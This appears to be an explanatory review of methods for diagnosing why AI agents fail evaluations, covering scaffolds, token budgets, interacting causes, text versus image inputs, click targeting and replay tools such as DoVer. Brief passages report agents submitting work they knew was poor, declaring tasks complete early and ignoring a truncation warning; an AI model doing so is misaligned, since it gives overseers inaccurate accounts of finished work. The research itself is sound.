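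The transcripts suggest why the products might not help in this kind of test. People mostly use them interactively and check the agent's work as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR wonders whether the model was reluctant to reopen items it had already ticked off its to-do list. METR could test that explanation by removing the list, but has not reported doing so.

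### Studies that find large scaffold effects

Other recent studies have found much larger differences. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench. The table compares CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold, with a general coding scaffold called OpenCode and with the model company's own product.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Codex or Claude Code |
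|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |

The amount of reasoning differed in some of these comparisons, and a difference of three tasks, like that between Opus 4.5's scores, could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did far worse with CORE-Agent than with Codex at the same reasoning setting, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so that scaffold is good enough for the tasks, but something about it does not suit GPT-5.4.

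Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures by cause and found 18 in which the agent had calculated the wrong quantity. Fourteen of these came from runs with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Opus 4.5 failed only seven tasks with CORE-Agent and Opus 4.6 failed none, so at least seven of the 14 wrong calculations were GPT-5.4's. With Codex, a different scaffold, GPT-5.4 failed only two tasks in total, so it must have solved at least five of those seven. Someone reading only the CORE-Agent transcripts might well have attributed these failures to a limit in the model's capability.

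Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered a similar comparison. Five models answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, three times with each of three scaffolds: ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that made a complete plan before acting. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points. Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for stronger models, but Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of the five models at this level.

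The 28-point gap probably overstates the scaffold's effect. It excludes runs that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so the excluded runs may have involved harder questions. ReAct also had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor, so its lower score may be due to its tools rather than its loop.

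*AgencyBench* (2026) seems to contradict METR most directly. It reports that Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's agent software than with the researchers' general scaffold, though the comparison used only ten scenarios. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2026 and found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given cost than the choice of model. In some cases one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the cost. But on GAIA, switching from the leaderboard's general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others.

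METR's result differs from these partly because the studies used different baselines. METR compared the products with scaffolds it had developed for agents working alone on long tasks. Those are harder to improve on than a scaffold that handles a particular model badly, as CORE-Agent does with GPT-5.4. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on their baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be tuned too closely to their benchmarks.

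The kind of task matters too. CORE-Bench agents have to install old software and run other people's code, and all six failures that Nadgir and colleagues attributed to software dependencies happened in OpenCode. GAIA tasks depend on searching the web, and scaffolds often supply different tools for that. Many of METR's tasks need little more than a command line, which every scaffold in its test provides. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by running the same scaffolds on all three sets of tasks.

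It is also unclear whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published SWE-bench scores, which range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, a benchmark with many broken tasks leaves little room for strong agents' scores to differ, and Starace found no such narrowing on GAIA's harder questions.

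A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out. An evaluator who compares only the totals would miss that the scaffold caused some failures and prevented others. The study also measured how consistent the ranking of models is across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect consistency. It estimated 0.85 on the original CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, though the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval: 0.004 to 0.577). The study recommends testing each model with several scaffolds. If these include commercial products like Claude Code, the results are harder to reproduce, as Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes.

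### Token budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens may have failed for another reason, which testers can check by raising the limit. In the joint government tests, Model E hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. When the testers doubled the limit to 5 million, its success rate hardly changed.

The transcripts suggest that Model E was stuck. In 55% of its runs, it produced nearly identical reasoning at consecutive steps. In 29%, it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. In one run, it wrote at both turn 71 and turn 72 that it was giving up because the system was not responding. Model F usually gave up long before the limit. Model E ran out of tokens as a result of its difficulties, but someone who read only the last line of each transcript would have thought the token shortage caused them.

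Evaluators can estimate the effect of a smaller budget without new runs by choosing a limit and counting a finished run as a success only if it succeeded within that limit. Seah and colleagues did this for a series of limits and found that both models gained little beyond 1 million tokens. Because the method uses the same runs at every limit, it adds no new random variation. But it can't show the effect of a larger budget than the agent had. It also assumes that the agent would have done the same things under a tighter limit, which may be wrong if the scaffold shows the agent how many tokens remain.

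Doubling the token limit once also tests only a small increase. In the cyberattack study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens, more than four doublings above Model E's original limit. Model E's flat curve between 1 and 5 million tokens makes a large gain beyond that range unlikely but does not rule it out.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) shows how a small increase can mislead. Two models attempted 161 general tasks with low, medium and high reasoning budgets, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. The score is the share of tasks a model passed in all three attempts.

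| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 34.2% | 55.9% |

The low budget caused many of Gemini's failures, as its results at the high setting showed. An evaluator who raised the budget only to medium would probably have concluded that it did not matter. For GPT-5.4, the same increases made little difference.

Budgets matter most when the limit cuts off useful work. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested coding agents under deliberately tight token limits, and their success rate rose from 63.0% to 82.4% as the limits loosened. The same limit can also constrain one model and not another. Every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion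 for Claude Opus 5.

If the agent stopped voluntarily, a larger budget is unlikely to help. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build a cheap program to process a large amount of data. In 39 of the 60 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the budget ran out. One agent looked at a file of millions of items, ignored a warning that the tool had shown only the beginning, and submitted 49 answers with almost its entire budget left. When the researchers removed the limit for runs that had hit it, some agents improved substantially, but others did not.

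More spending can also fail to help because the agent has already made a mistake. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a benchmark in which agents investigate a past attack, the agents that spent the most were not necessarily the best. They often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key evidence. The rise on Cybench contrasts with Model E's flat results there, so whether a larger budget helps depends on the model as well as the task.

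### Causes that work only together

So far, each test has changed one thing. This can fail when two causes block the same task. Suppose an agent has to open an encrypted archive. It has no password-cracking program and a budget of 2 million tokens. Without the program, it writes its own, which is far too slow however many tokens it has. With the program, it finds the password, but reading the archive's contents takes more tokens than it has left. An evaluator makes 20 runs with each combination:

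| Invented example | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No cracking program | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Cracking program installed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

An evaluator who adds only the missing program sees no improvement and concludes that the missing tool didn't cause the failure. Raising only the budget also has no effect, so the evaluator rules that out too and may decide that the model lacks the skill. Both conclusions about the set-up are wrong, because the agent can do the task 70% of the time when it has both the program and the larger budget.

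Statisticians call this an interaction. They measure it as a difference between two differences, the definition that *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) also uses:

interaction = (both changes − larger budget only) − (program only − neither change)

The interaction here is (70 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 90. If it were zero, the program would help equally at either budget. Because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four success rates instead of two, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single difference typically takes about twice as many runs of each set-up.

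Two components can also substitute for each other. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had GPT-5.2 translate 400 mathematical theorems into Lean, a language that a computer can check. They tested every combination of three tools: feedback from the Lean compiler, a search tool for looking up definitions, and a smaller model that drafts translations. They kept the general instructions the same and changed only the descriptions of the available tools. Averaged over runs with and without the drafting model, the share of correct translations was:

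| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback | 22.1% | 34.5% |
| Compiler feedback | 60.0% | 61.3% |

Search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback but only about 1 point with it, probably because the compiler's error messages already reveal most wrong definitions. The set-up with no tools produced a single answer instead of working in a loop, which could exaggerate the benefit of the first tool. But the pattern was similar when every set-up used the loop and had the drafting model, with search adding 11.5 points without feedback and 1.8 with it. Compiler feedback added 32.3 points on average, partly because it lets the agent check in advance that a translation compiles, which the grader requires.

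Adding one component at a time to a weak set-up misses the benefit of components that help only together, like the cracking program and the budget, while removing one at a time from a strong set-up misses the benefit of those that can replace each other, like search and compiler feedback. The latter may have happened in the Palisade ablation. Apart from switching to a smaller model, no single change reduced the number of tasks solved by more than eight, although the new set-up as a whole had let GPT-4o solve 36 more. Part of the gap may also be due to changes that the ablation did not test separately.

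Testing every combination avoids both problems, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested a selected eight of the 16 possible combinations of four components. This is enough to separate each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs. It cannot always identify which pair interacts, because each pair's interaction is mixed with that of the other two components.

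*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that changing one thing at a time is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about a component. That is reasonable for testing a claim that a component helps, since one failed comparison puts the claim in doubt. To rule out causes of failure, it is safer to start by applying all the plausible fixes at once. If success rises, the evaluator can then remove the fixes one at a time. In the archive example, this takes at most four set-ups, and removing either fix lowers success from 70% to 10%. The two losses add up to 120 points, twice the total gain, so it would be a mistake to add them or to ask what share of the failures each cause explains. If success does not rise, a capability limit becomes more likely, although one harmful change in the package could be hiding the benefit of the others.

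## Giving the same task in text and in images

A missing tool limits what an agent can do. The form of a task can also cause failures, by limiting what the agent takes in. In InterCode's task 55, GPT-4o solved the exercise once the researchers typed out some characters that it would otherwise have had to read from a picture. Evaluators can repeat this test across a whole benchmark by giving a model every task in both forms. *TokenSwap* (2026) presents a benchmark that replaces words with pictures of the things they name, and defines the modality gap as

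modality gap = score with text − score with images

A positive gap means that the images caused some of the failures, provided that both versions contain the same information and require the same work. (As *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) explains, researchers also use "modality gap" for the tendency of models to represent text and images in separate regions internally.)

To give models the same information in both forms, *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses four subjects that already have one standard notation in text and another in images. The 21 models tested frequently did worse with images, and they fairly often gave different answers to the two versions of a question. Equal scores on text and images can therefore hide failures that each form caused, so evaluators should compare results task by task.

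### Grid puzzles as digits and as pictures

Much of the research uses puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the colours, but evaluators usually give models rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on text and image versions of ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved in one attempt.

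| Model | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, solved 73%. Without Python, the gaps of 55 to 72 points between text and images are far too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who used only images might have concluded that these models could hardly solve such puzzles. Python probably helped o3 because it let the model read the grids with image-processing software.

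Part of the gap may come from difficulty writing the answer rather than seeing the puzzle. The models had to answer with a grid of digits in both conditions. A model given text can copy much of that grid from its input, but a model given images has to work out the grid's size and turn every colour into a digit. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Some failures therefore happened after the model had understood the puzzle. Asking the model to pick the right answer from several grids would remove the need to write one out.

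A transcription task can also test perception without a puzzle. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked three models to transcribe fifteen 15-by-15 grids of filled and empty cells. In one set of images, the characters "#" and "." marked the cells. In the other, the filled cells were plain black squares. Claude Opus 4.6 found the filled cells with an F1 score of 83% when they were characters and 30% when they were squares. ChatGPT 5.2's score fell from 84% to 39%, and Gemini 3 Thinking's from 63% to 29%.

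The task requires no rule, so these are failures of perception or transcription. Both versions were images, so the difficulty was in locating shapes rather than in processing images in general. A model that easily reads a screenshot full of words may still misread a game board.

### Separating perception from reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, split solving a visual puzzle into two stages. A model first describes each image separately, so it cannot compare the images to look for the rule. A model then receives all the images with their descriptions and tries to solve the puzzle. If the descriptions raise the success rate, poor perception probably caused some of the failures.

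The researchers used three benchmarks. Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids. In Bongard-LOGO, models identify which drawings share a concept, and in ACRE, they identify which objects make a board light up. The researchers also read samples of the models' reasoning and attributed each failure to perception or reasoning.

| Benchmark and model | Success without → with descriptions | Share of failures removed | Share of failures labelled as perception errors |
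|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.1% → 20.1% | 13% | 89% |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62% → 73% | 29% | 84% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22% → 34.5% | 16% | 84% |

The last column counts errors on both the example images and the test image, in runs without descriptions. The study's headline figure is about 80%.

Far more failures were labeled as perception errors than the descriptions removed. One reason is that the models wrote their own descriptions, which repeated many of their mistakes. When GPT-4o described the ACRE images for LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, LLaVA's success rate rose from 22% to 82.5%. That removed 78% of its failures, close to the 84% expected from the labels. GPT-4o reached 93% on its own.

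Another reason is that the researchers labeled each failure by the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes first. A model that misreads a grid may also be unable to find the rule, but the label records only the misreading. In the Mini-ARC sample, descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but total failures fell only from 44 to 37 because reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. About half of the puzzles that no longer failed on perception failed on reasoning instead. The labels are therefore a poor estimate of how many puzzles GPT-4o would solve if it saw them perfectly.

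The two-stage method lets the model write more before it answers, so Wang and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole improvement to better perception. A fairer baseline would give the one-stage model the same number of tokens. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Images can even help with part of a puzzle. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) used 400 ARC puzzles to test separately how well a model found a rule and how well it applied one. To test rule-finding, they showed the examples as text or as images, then had the model apply its rule in text. To test rule application, they took the rule the model had found from images and presented the grids as text or as images.

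| Model | Finding the rule: text → images | Applying the rule: text → images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% → 13.5% | 13.5% → 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% → 38.8% | 38.8% → 23.8% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% → 45.5% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

Images helped all three models slightly in finding the rule but hurt them much more in applying it, which requires knowing the exact position of every cell. An evaluator who compared only the text and image scores for the whole puzzle would find that images lowered the score, and might wrongly infer that the models could not see the patterns.

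### How a text version can mislead

Suppose a puzzle contains this grid, in which 0 is empty, 3 is green and 7 is orange:

```
0 3 0 0
0 3 0 7
0 3 0 7
0 0 0 0
```

The model has to infer from similar examples that the rule is to remove the shorter bar. If it succeeds with text but fails with a picture, that does not prove that it can reason but cannot see.

The text version of a task may already contain part of the reasoning. In a description such as "a green bar three cells tall and an orange bar two cells tall", the cells are already grouped into objects and measured, which is most of the puzzle. A model that could not do this itself could still succeed. To control for this, the same task can be given as a bare list of cells, such as "row 1, column 2: green". If the model succeeds with the description but fails with the list, the description may have supplied reasoning that the puzzle was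 supposed to test.

However, a list or grid of digits can also make spatial patterns harder to find. In the picture, the three green cells touch. In the rows of digits, three other digits separate each 3 from the next, and in a grid 30 cells wide there would be 29. The model may then fail with text as well as with the picture, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it cannot reason. To check, the evaluator can swap rows and columns:

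```
0 0 0 0
3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0
0 7 7 0
```

The rule is the same, but each bar is now an unbroken string of digits. If success rises with text and stays the same with pictures, the order of the digits was the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that this swap hardly affects the rules models find from pictures but can change those they find from text. In one of their puzzles, GPT-4o inferred from the digits that the rule was to select the most common number, but correctly inferred from the picture that it was to keep the large connected blocks. Another way to check a description in words is to ask someone to redraw the grid from it. If they can't, the description has left something out.

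Text may also resemble the model's training data more closely, or allow shortcuts that a picture does not. If the shorter bar happens to have the larger digit in every example, "remove the larger number" solves the puzzle, even though the digits are arbitrary codes for colours. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour code. Reassigning the digits among the colours would break such coincidences while keeping the familiar format.

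Beger and colleagues tested the effect of the text format by replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. They attribute this to training on ARC puzzles in the usual digits. The symbols could also be harder for the model to process for other reasons, so reordered digits would be a good second control. The 14-point drop on the original puzzles is much smaller than the gaps between text and images on ConceptARC, so familiar digits are unlikely to explain most of those gaps, although the models and puzzles differ.

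A model may have seen the puzzles in training, as well as the format, since ConceptARC has been public since 2023. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, and the best of eight open reasoning models solved 63% of the test grids. Those models received only text, so the study does not measure the gap between text and image performance. Giving models the new puzzles in both forms would show whether the gap remains without memorised answers.

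Evaluators should put equal effort into the text and image versions of a task. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system whose developers compared nine ways of writing a grid as text before choosing one. Comparing the best of nine text formats with the only image format tried would exaggerate any advantage of text.

### Changing what a game-playing agent sees

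In games, an early error affects everything the agent sees later, so it is harder to tell from the transcript whether poor vision caused the failure. *VideoGameBench* (2025) attributes many failures to vision based on reading runs, but also reports poor planning and memory. *V-MAGE* (2025) changed the input by giving models a text description of the game state in Flappy Bird and Pong. Larger models generally improved, so vision had been limiting them. It was only one cause of the failures, though, because the larger models still scored far below people and some smaller models got worse.

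The input format can also affect behaviour that looks like poor planning, such as repeating the same actions. In all but one of the tasks compared in *VisGym* (2026), agents repeated actions much less often when they received text instead of images.

For a newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, several researchers have blamed the text instead. It consists of games without instructions, and the standard set-up gives the model each screen as a 64 by 64 grid of numbers. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the agent used:

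level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, replaced the numbers with images in the standard scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 47.3 out of 100. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the images, because the 13.3 is a published result from a different interface to the model. With that caveat, the rise looks like a modality gap in the opposite direction, with text causing the failures.

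Han and colleagues then built a better scaffold, which let the model keep notes and look back at any earlier screen. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 with images in this scaffold. It performed about as well when they replaced the images with text grids, so the model can play these games from text, though the agent used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million.

A likely explanation is that the text filled the context window. One action can produce up to seven screens, which take about 28,000 tokens as text but only 2,200 as images. The standard scaffold keeps 175,000 tokens and discards the oldest turns, so it would hold only about six such turns as text. If this is right, the input format mattered because the scaffold discarded earlier turns, and either using images or keeping more turns would have removed many of the failures. Running text grids in the standard scaffold through the same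 interface as the images would test this.

### Supplying a correct description

Evaluators can also bypass perception by telling the model what is on the screen. If it still fails, something other than perception must be wrong. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted a difficult level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. It used up its actions on objects that did nothing when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions when given a correct written briefing. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and that faulty perception caused the failure.

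The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because Banwait does not report repeated trials of this comparison and the briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked. Players are supposed to discover these things by experimenting, so the briefing supplied part of the solution as well as a description of the screen. A better test would compare a briefing that gives only shapes, colours and positions with one that also gives the rules. If only the second helps, the model's problem was working out the rules. The software in Banwait's own agent uses a similar distinction, giving the model geometric relations as facts and the roles of objects as guesses to test.

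### Screenshots and page text for computer-use agents

Agents that operate websites and desktop programs can receive a screenshot, structured text or both. The text is usually an accessibility tree, which is an outline of a page's buttons, links and other elements. Software that helps blind people also uses this tree. A link might appear in the tree as a numbered line with its name and the word "clickable".

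*HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, reports that agents generally succeeded more often with accessibility trees than with screenshots alone. This suggests that the screenshots caused some failures, but the tree may help in two ways. The agent doesn't have to read an image, and in many set-ups it can also click an element by giving its number instead of its coordinates.

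*ComponentBench* (2026) can separate these effects. In one condition, agents receive a screenshot and an accessibility tree and refer to elements by number. In another, they receive a screenshot with the numbers drawn on it. In a third, they receive a plain screenshot and must give coordinates. A difference in performance between the first and second conditions would mostly reflect the text, and a difference between the second and third would mostly reflect the difficulty of giving accurate coordinates. A fourth condition uses a separate framework that allows up to 80 actions instead of 20, so comparing it with the others cannot isolate the effect of the input.

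Adding images to text does not always help. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 calendar tasks when given only the accessibility tree and 9 of 105 when also given a screenshot. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding a screenshot runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 4. The lack of a screenshot therefore explains few of the failures, if any. On *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogy puzzles, adding images to the text lowered most models' scores.

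Page text and screenshots often contain different information. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses screenshots in its main experiments partly because accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. Text can also include things that are not on the screen. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, therefore divides its games into those whose text state a player could derive from the screenshot and those whose text contains more, such as off-screen characters. Only the first group allows a fair comparison, and in those games the models did substantially worse with images alone.

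The way a page's text is presented can affect how well an agent uses it. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) reports that reorganising accessibility trees and removing repetition raised an agent's success rate from 15.6% to 20.7%. An agent that fails with page text may therefore need clearer text rather than an image.

### Supplying the correct click target

An agent may understand a screenshot and still click in the wrong place. In one example from *PACT* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps, the model correctly planned to press a button labelled "View results" but clicked an unrelated size option. To test whether such errors explain an agent's failures, an evaluator can let the model name its target in words and have a person or a program click it. Any failures that remain have another cause, such as planning. Researchers used this method with web agents in 2024.

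The evaluator has to make the click the model planned, even if the plan is wrong. In another *PACT* example, the model planned to edit the body of an email when the right action was to press "Send". If the evaluator clicked "Send", that would correct the plan as well as the click, and the evaluator would wrongly count a planning error as a clicking error.

*MMBench-GUI* (2025) compares the benefit of better click targeting with that of better planning and concludes that targeting was the main bottleneck. It also reports that success rose roughly in line with targeting accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence, because models that locate buttons more accurately may also plan better. Replacing only the part of the agent that chooses coordinates, while the same model writes the plans, avoids this problem. This test still gives only a lower limit on the failures due to poor targeting, because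 the replacement will miss some buttons too.

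## Editing a failed run and running it again

Many explanations for a failure concern a single step partway through the run, whereas a new tool, a larger budget or a different input format can affect the run from its first step. An evaluator may think, for example, that a team of agents failed because its planner gave the browsing agent a bad instruction at step 12. To test this, the evaluator can use what researchers call replay, which means restoring the run to just before step 12, replacing the instruction and letting the agents continue to see whether they now succeed.

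### Restoring the earlier state

A replay is a fair test only if everything before the edit matches the original run, including the agents' messages, files and open web pages. How hard this is depends on the environment. Canale and Soulis used a simulated office in which the same action always has the same result, so they could repeat the recorded actions and check that every result matched the original exactly. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a method for improving scaffolds, replays programming runs from a fresh copy of the original code.

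Runs on live websites are harder to repeat because the sites change. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a program that restarts a team of agents and answers each call to a model or tool with the recorded result until the run reaches the step under test. The replay stops if an agent makes a request that differs from the recorded one.

From that step on, the agent runs live again, so the outcome can change even if nobody has edited the run. Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failed web runs three times each without correcting anything. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of the replays, compared with 68.0% when they reran the tasks from the start. They set the model's temperature to 0, which makes its output as predictable as possible, but three replays of one run still produced three different unsupported answers. In another replay, a request to Wikipedia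 that had worked in the original run returned an error. Restoring the earlier steps helped reproduce the failure most when there were many of them, but in 71% of cases only two or three recorded events came before the suspected step.

### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

Ma and colleagues built DoVer after finding that many of the human labels in Who&When were uncertain. Instead of comparing a diagnosis with a label, DoVer acts on the diagnosis and reruns the agents. It has four stages:

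1. **Splitting the run.** A language model divides the transcript into "trials", each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out. A new trial begins whenever the team makes a new plan.
2. **Diagnosis.** For each trial, the model names a faulty step, the agent responsible and the reason.
3. **Editing.** The model turns the diagnosis into a small edit. It can rewrite the plan of the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) or an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent. It cannot change the other agents or their tools.
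4. **Re-running.** DoVer restores the saved state, inserts the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times for each edit.

An edit may help without leading to a correct final answer. To measure this, a model turns a human solution of the task into at most five milestones and counts how many of them the team reached:

progress = (milestones reached after the edit − milestones reached originally) ÷ total milestones

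A model also judges whether the agents carried out the edit. Each diagnosis then gets one of four verdicts:

- **Validated:** at least two of the three re-runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and make at least 20% more progress, which is about one milestone.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and the agents carry out the edit in at least two but make less progress than that.
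- **Inconclusive:** anything else. Often the agents did not do what the edit told them to.

DoVer validated its diagnosis in a task about the architects of a Chicago landmark. The agents needed an entry from the first week of August 2015 in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures, but the browsing agent kept scrolling past it. DoVer edited the run to tell the browsing agent to search the archive for those dates and look for words such as "city lights". The agents then found the entry and worked out the answer.

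In the refuted example, the team had to find when a particular train on Florida's Tri-Rail line was due in Pompano Beach. DoVer's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so the edit added an instruction to open it. The agent opened the file, and the team still failed. The agent had already opened the same file in the original run, so a careful reader of the transcript could have rejected the diagnosis without a replay.

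### DoVer's results

Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on failures by two teams of agents. One was Magentic-One, the five-agent team that also appears in Who&When, and the other worked on maths problems from the GSMPlus set. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the diagnoses and edits. GPT-5 judged progress and whether the agents had followed the edits.

| Tasks | Edited trials | Successful re-runs | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
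|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Ma and colleagues give no verdicts for GSMPlus. They edited 234 trials across the other three sets. DoVer validated 49 of the diagnoses, partially validated 16, refuted 46 and was inconclusive on 123. It fully validated 44% of the 111 diagnoses it could decide. Ma and colleagues conclude that DoVer "verifies or falsifies most hypotheses", but this is true only of the easier GAIA tasks.

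The 44% is a rough estimate of how often the diagnoses were right, and the rules bias it upwards. A diagnosis counts as validated if two re-runs succeed, even if the agents ignored the edit, but it counts as refuted only if the re-runs fail and the agents followed the edit.

An edit can also help for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. The model that wrote the edits was given the correct answer, which could have shaped its advice even though it had instructions not to reveal the answer. In the Chicago example, the edit stopped the scrolling but also supplied a complete search strategy. Canale and Soulis limit this kind of help by allowing only one replacement action and deleting any free text in it that could carry advice to the agent.

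DoVer can also label a correct diagnosis "refuted", because the edit may be a poor fix for the fault or a second fault may still block the task. The label therefore means only that this edit was not enough, and the diagnosis may still describe part of the problem.

Some inconclusive tests revealed things the browsing agent could not do. In one GAIA task, the team had to follow a link at the bottom of an online article. The edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. Reading other inconclusive runs, Ma and colleagues found that the agent also could not process PDF files. They added a scrolling tool and fixed the PDF handling, and DoVer's edits then solved three tasks that had been inconclusive. Ma and colleagues do not report whether the agent would have solved these tasks with the improved tools alone, so the edits may have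 been unnecessary.

### Successes that would have happened anyway

Ma and colleagues do not report re-running any trial from the same point without an edit. They compare DoVer with two methods in which a model criticises the team's final answer and then tries to improve it. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. But both started from the end of the run, so we can't tell from them how often the team would have succeeded if DoVer had restarted it earlier and changed nothing.

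Without that control, luck can look like a correct diagnosis. If an agent succeeds with probability p whenever it restarts, the probability that a useless edit passes DoVer's two-of-three test is

P(validated) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time by chance, this is 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216, so 21.6% of useless edits would count as validated. DoVer also edits several trials in each failed run, averaging four in the GAIA tasks from Who&When. If all four edits were useless and their outcomes independent, the probability that at least one would count as validated is 1 − 0.784⁴, or about 62%.

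A chance success rate of 30% is realistic for some agents. When Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failures from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had already excluded failures that often became successes when restarted unchanged. The rate also seems to depend on the step. In one run, unchanged restarts succeeded zero times out of five from step 34, three out of five from step 42 and one out of five from step 43. The control therefore has to start from the same step as the edit.

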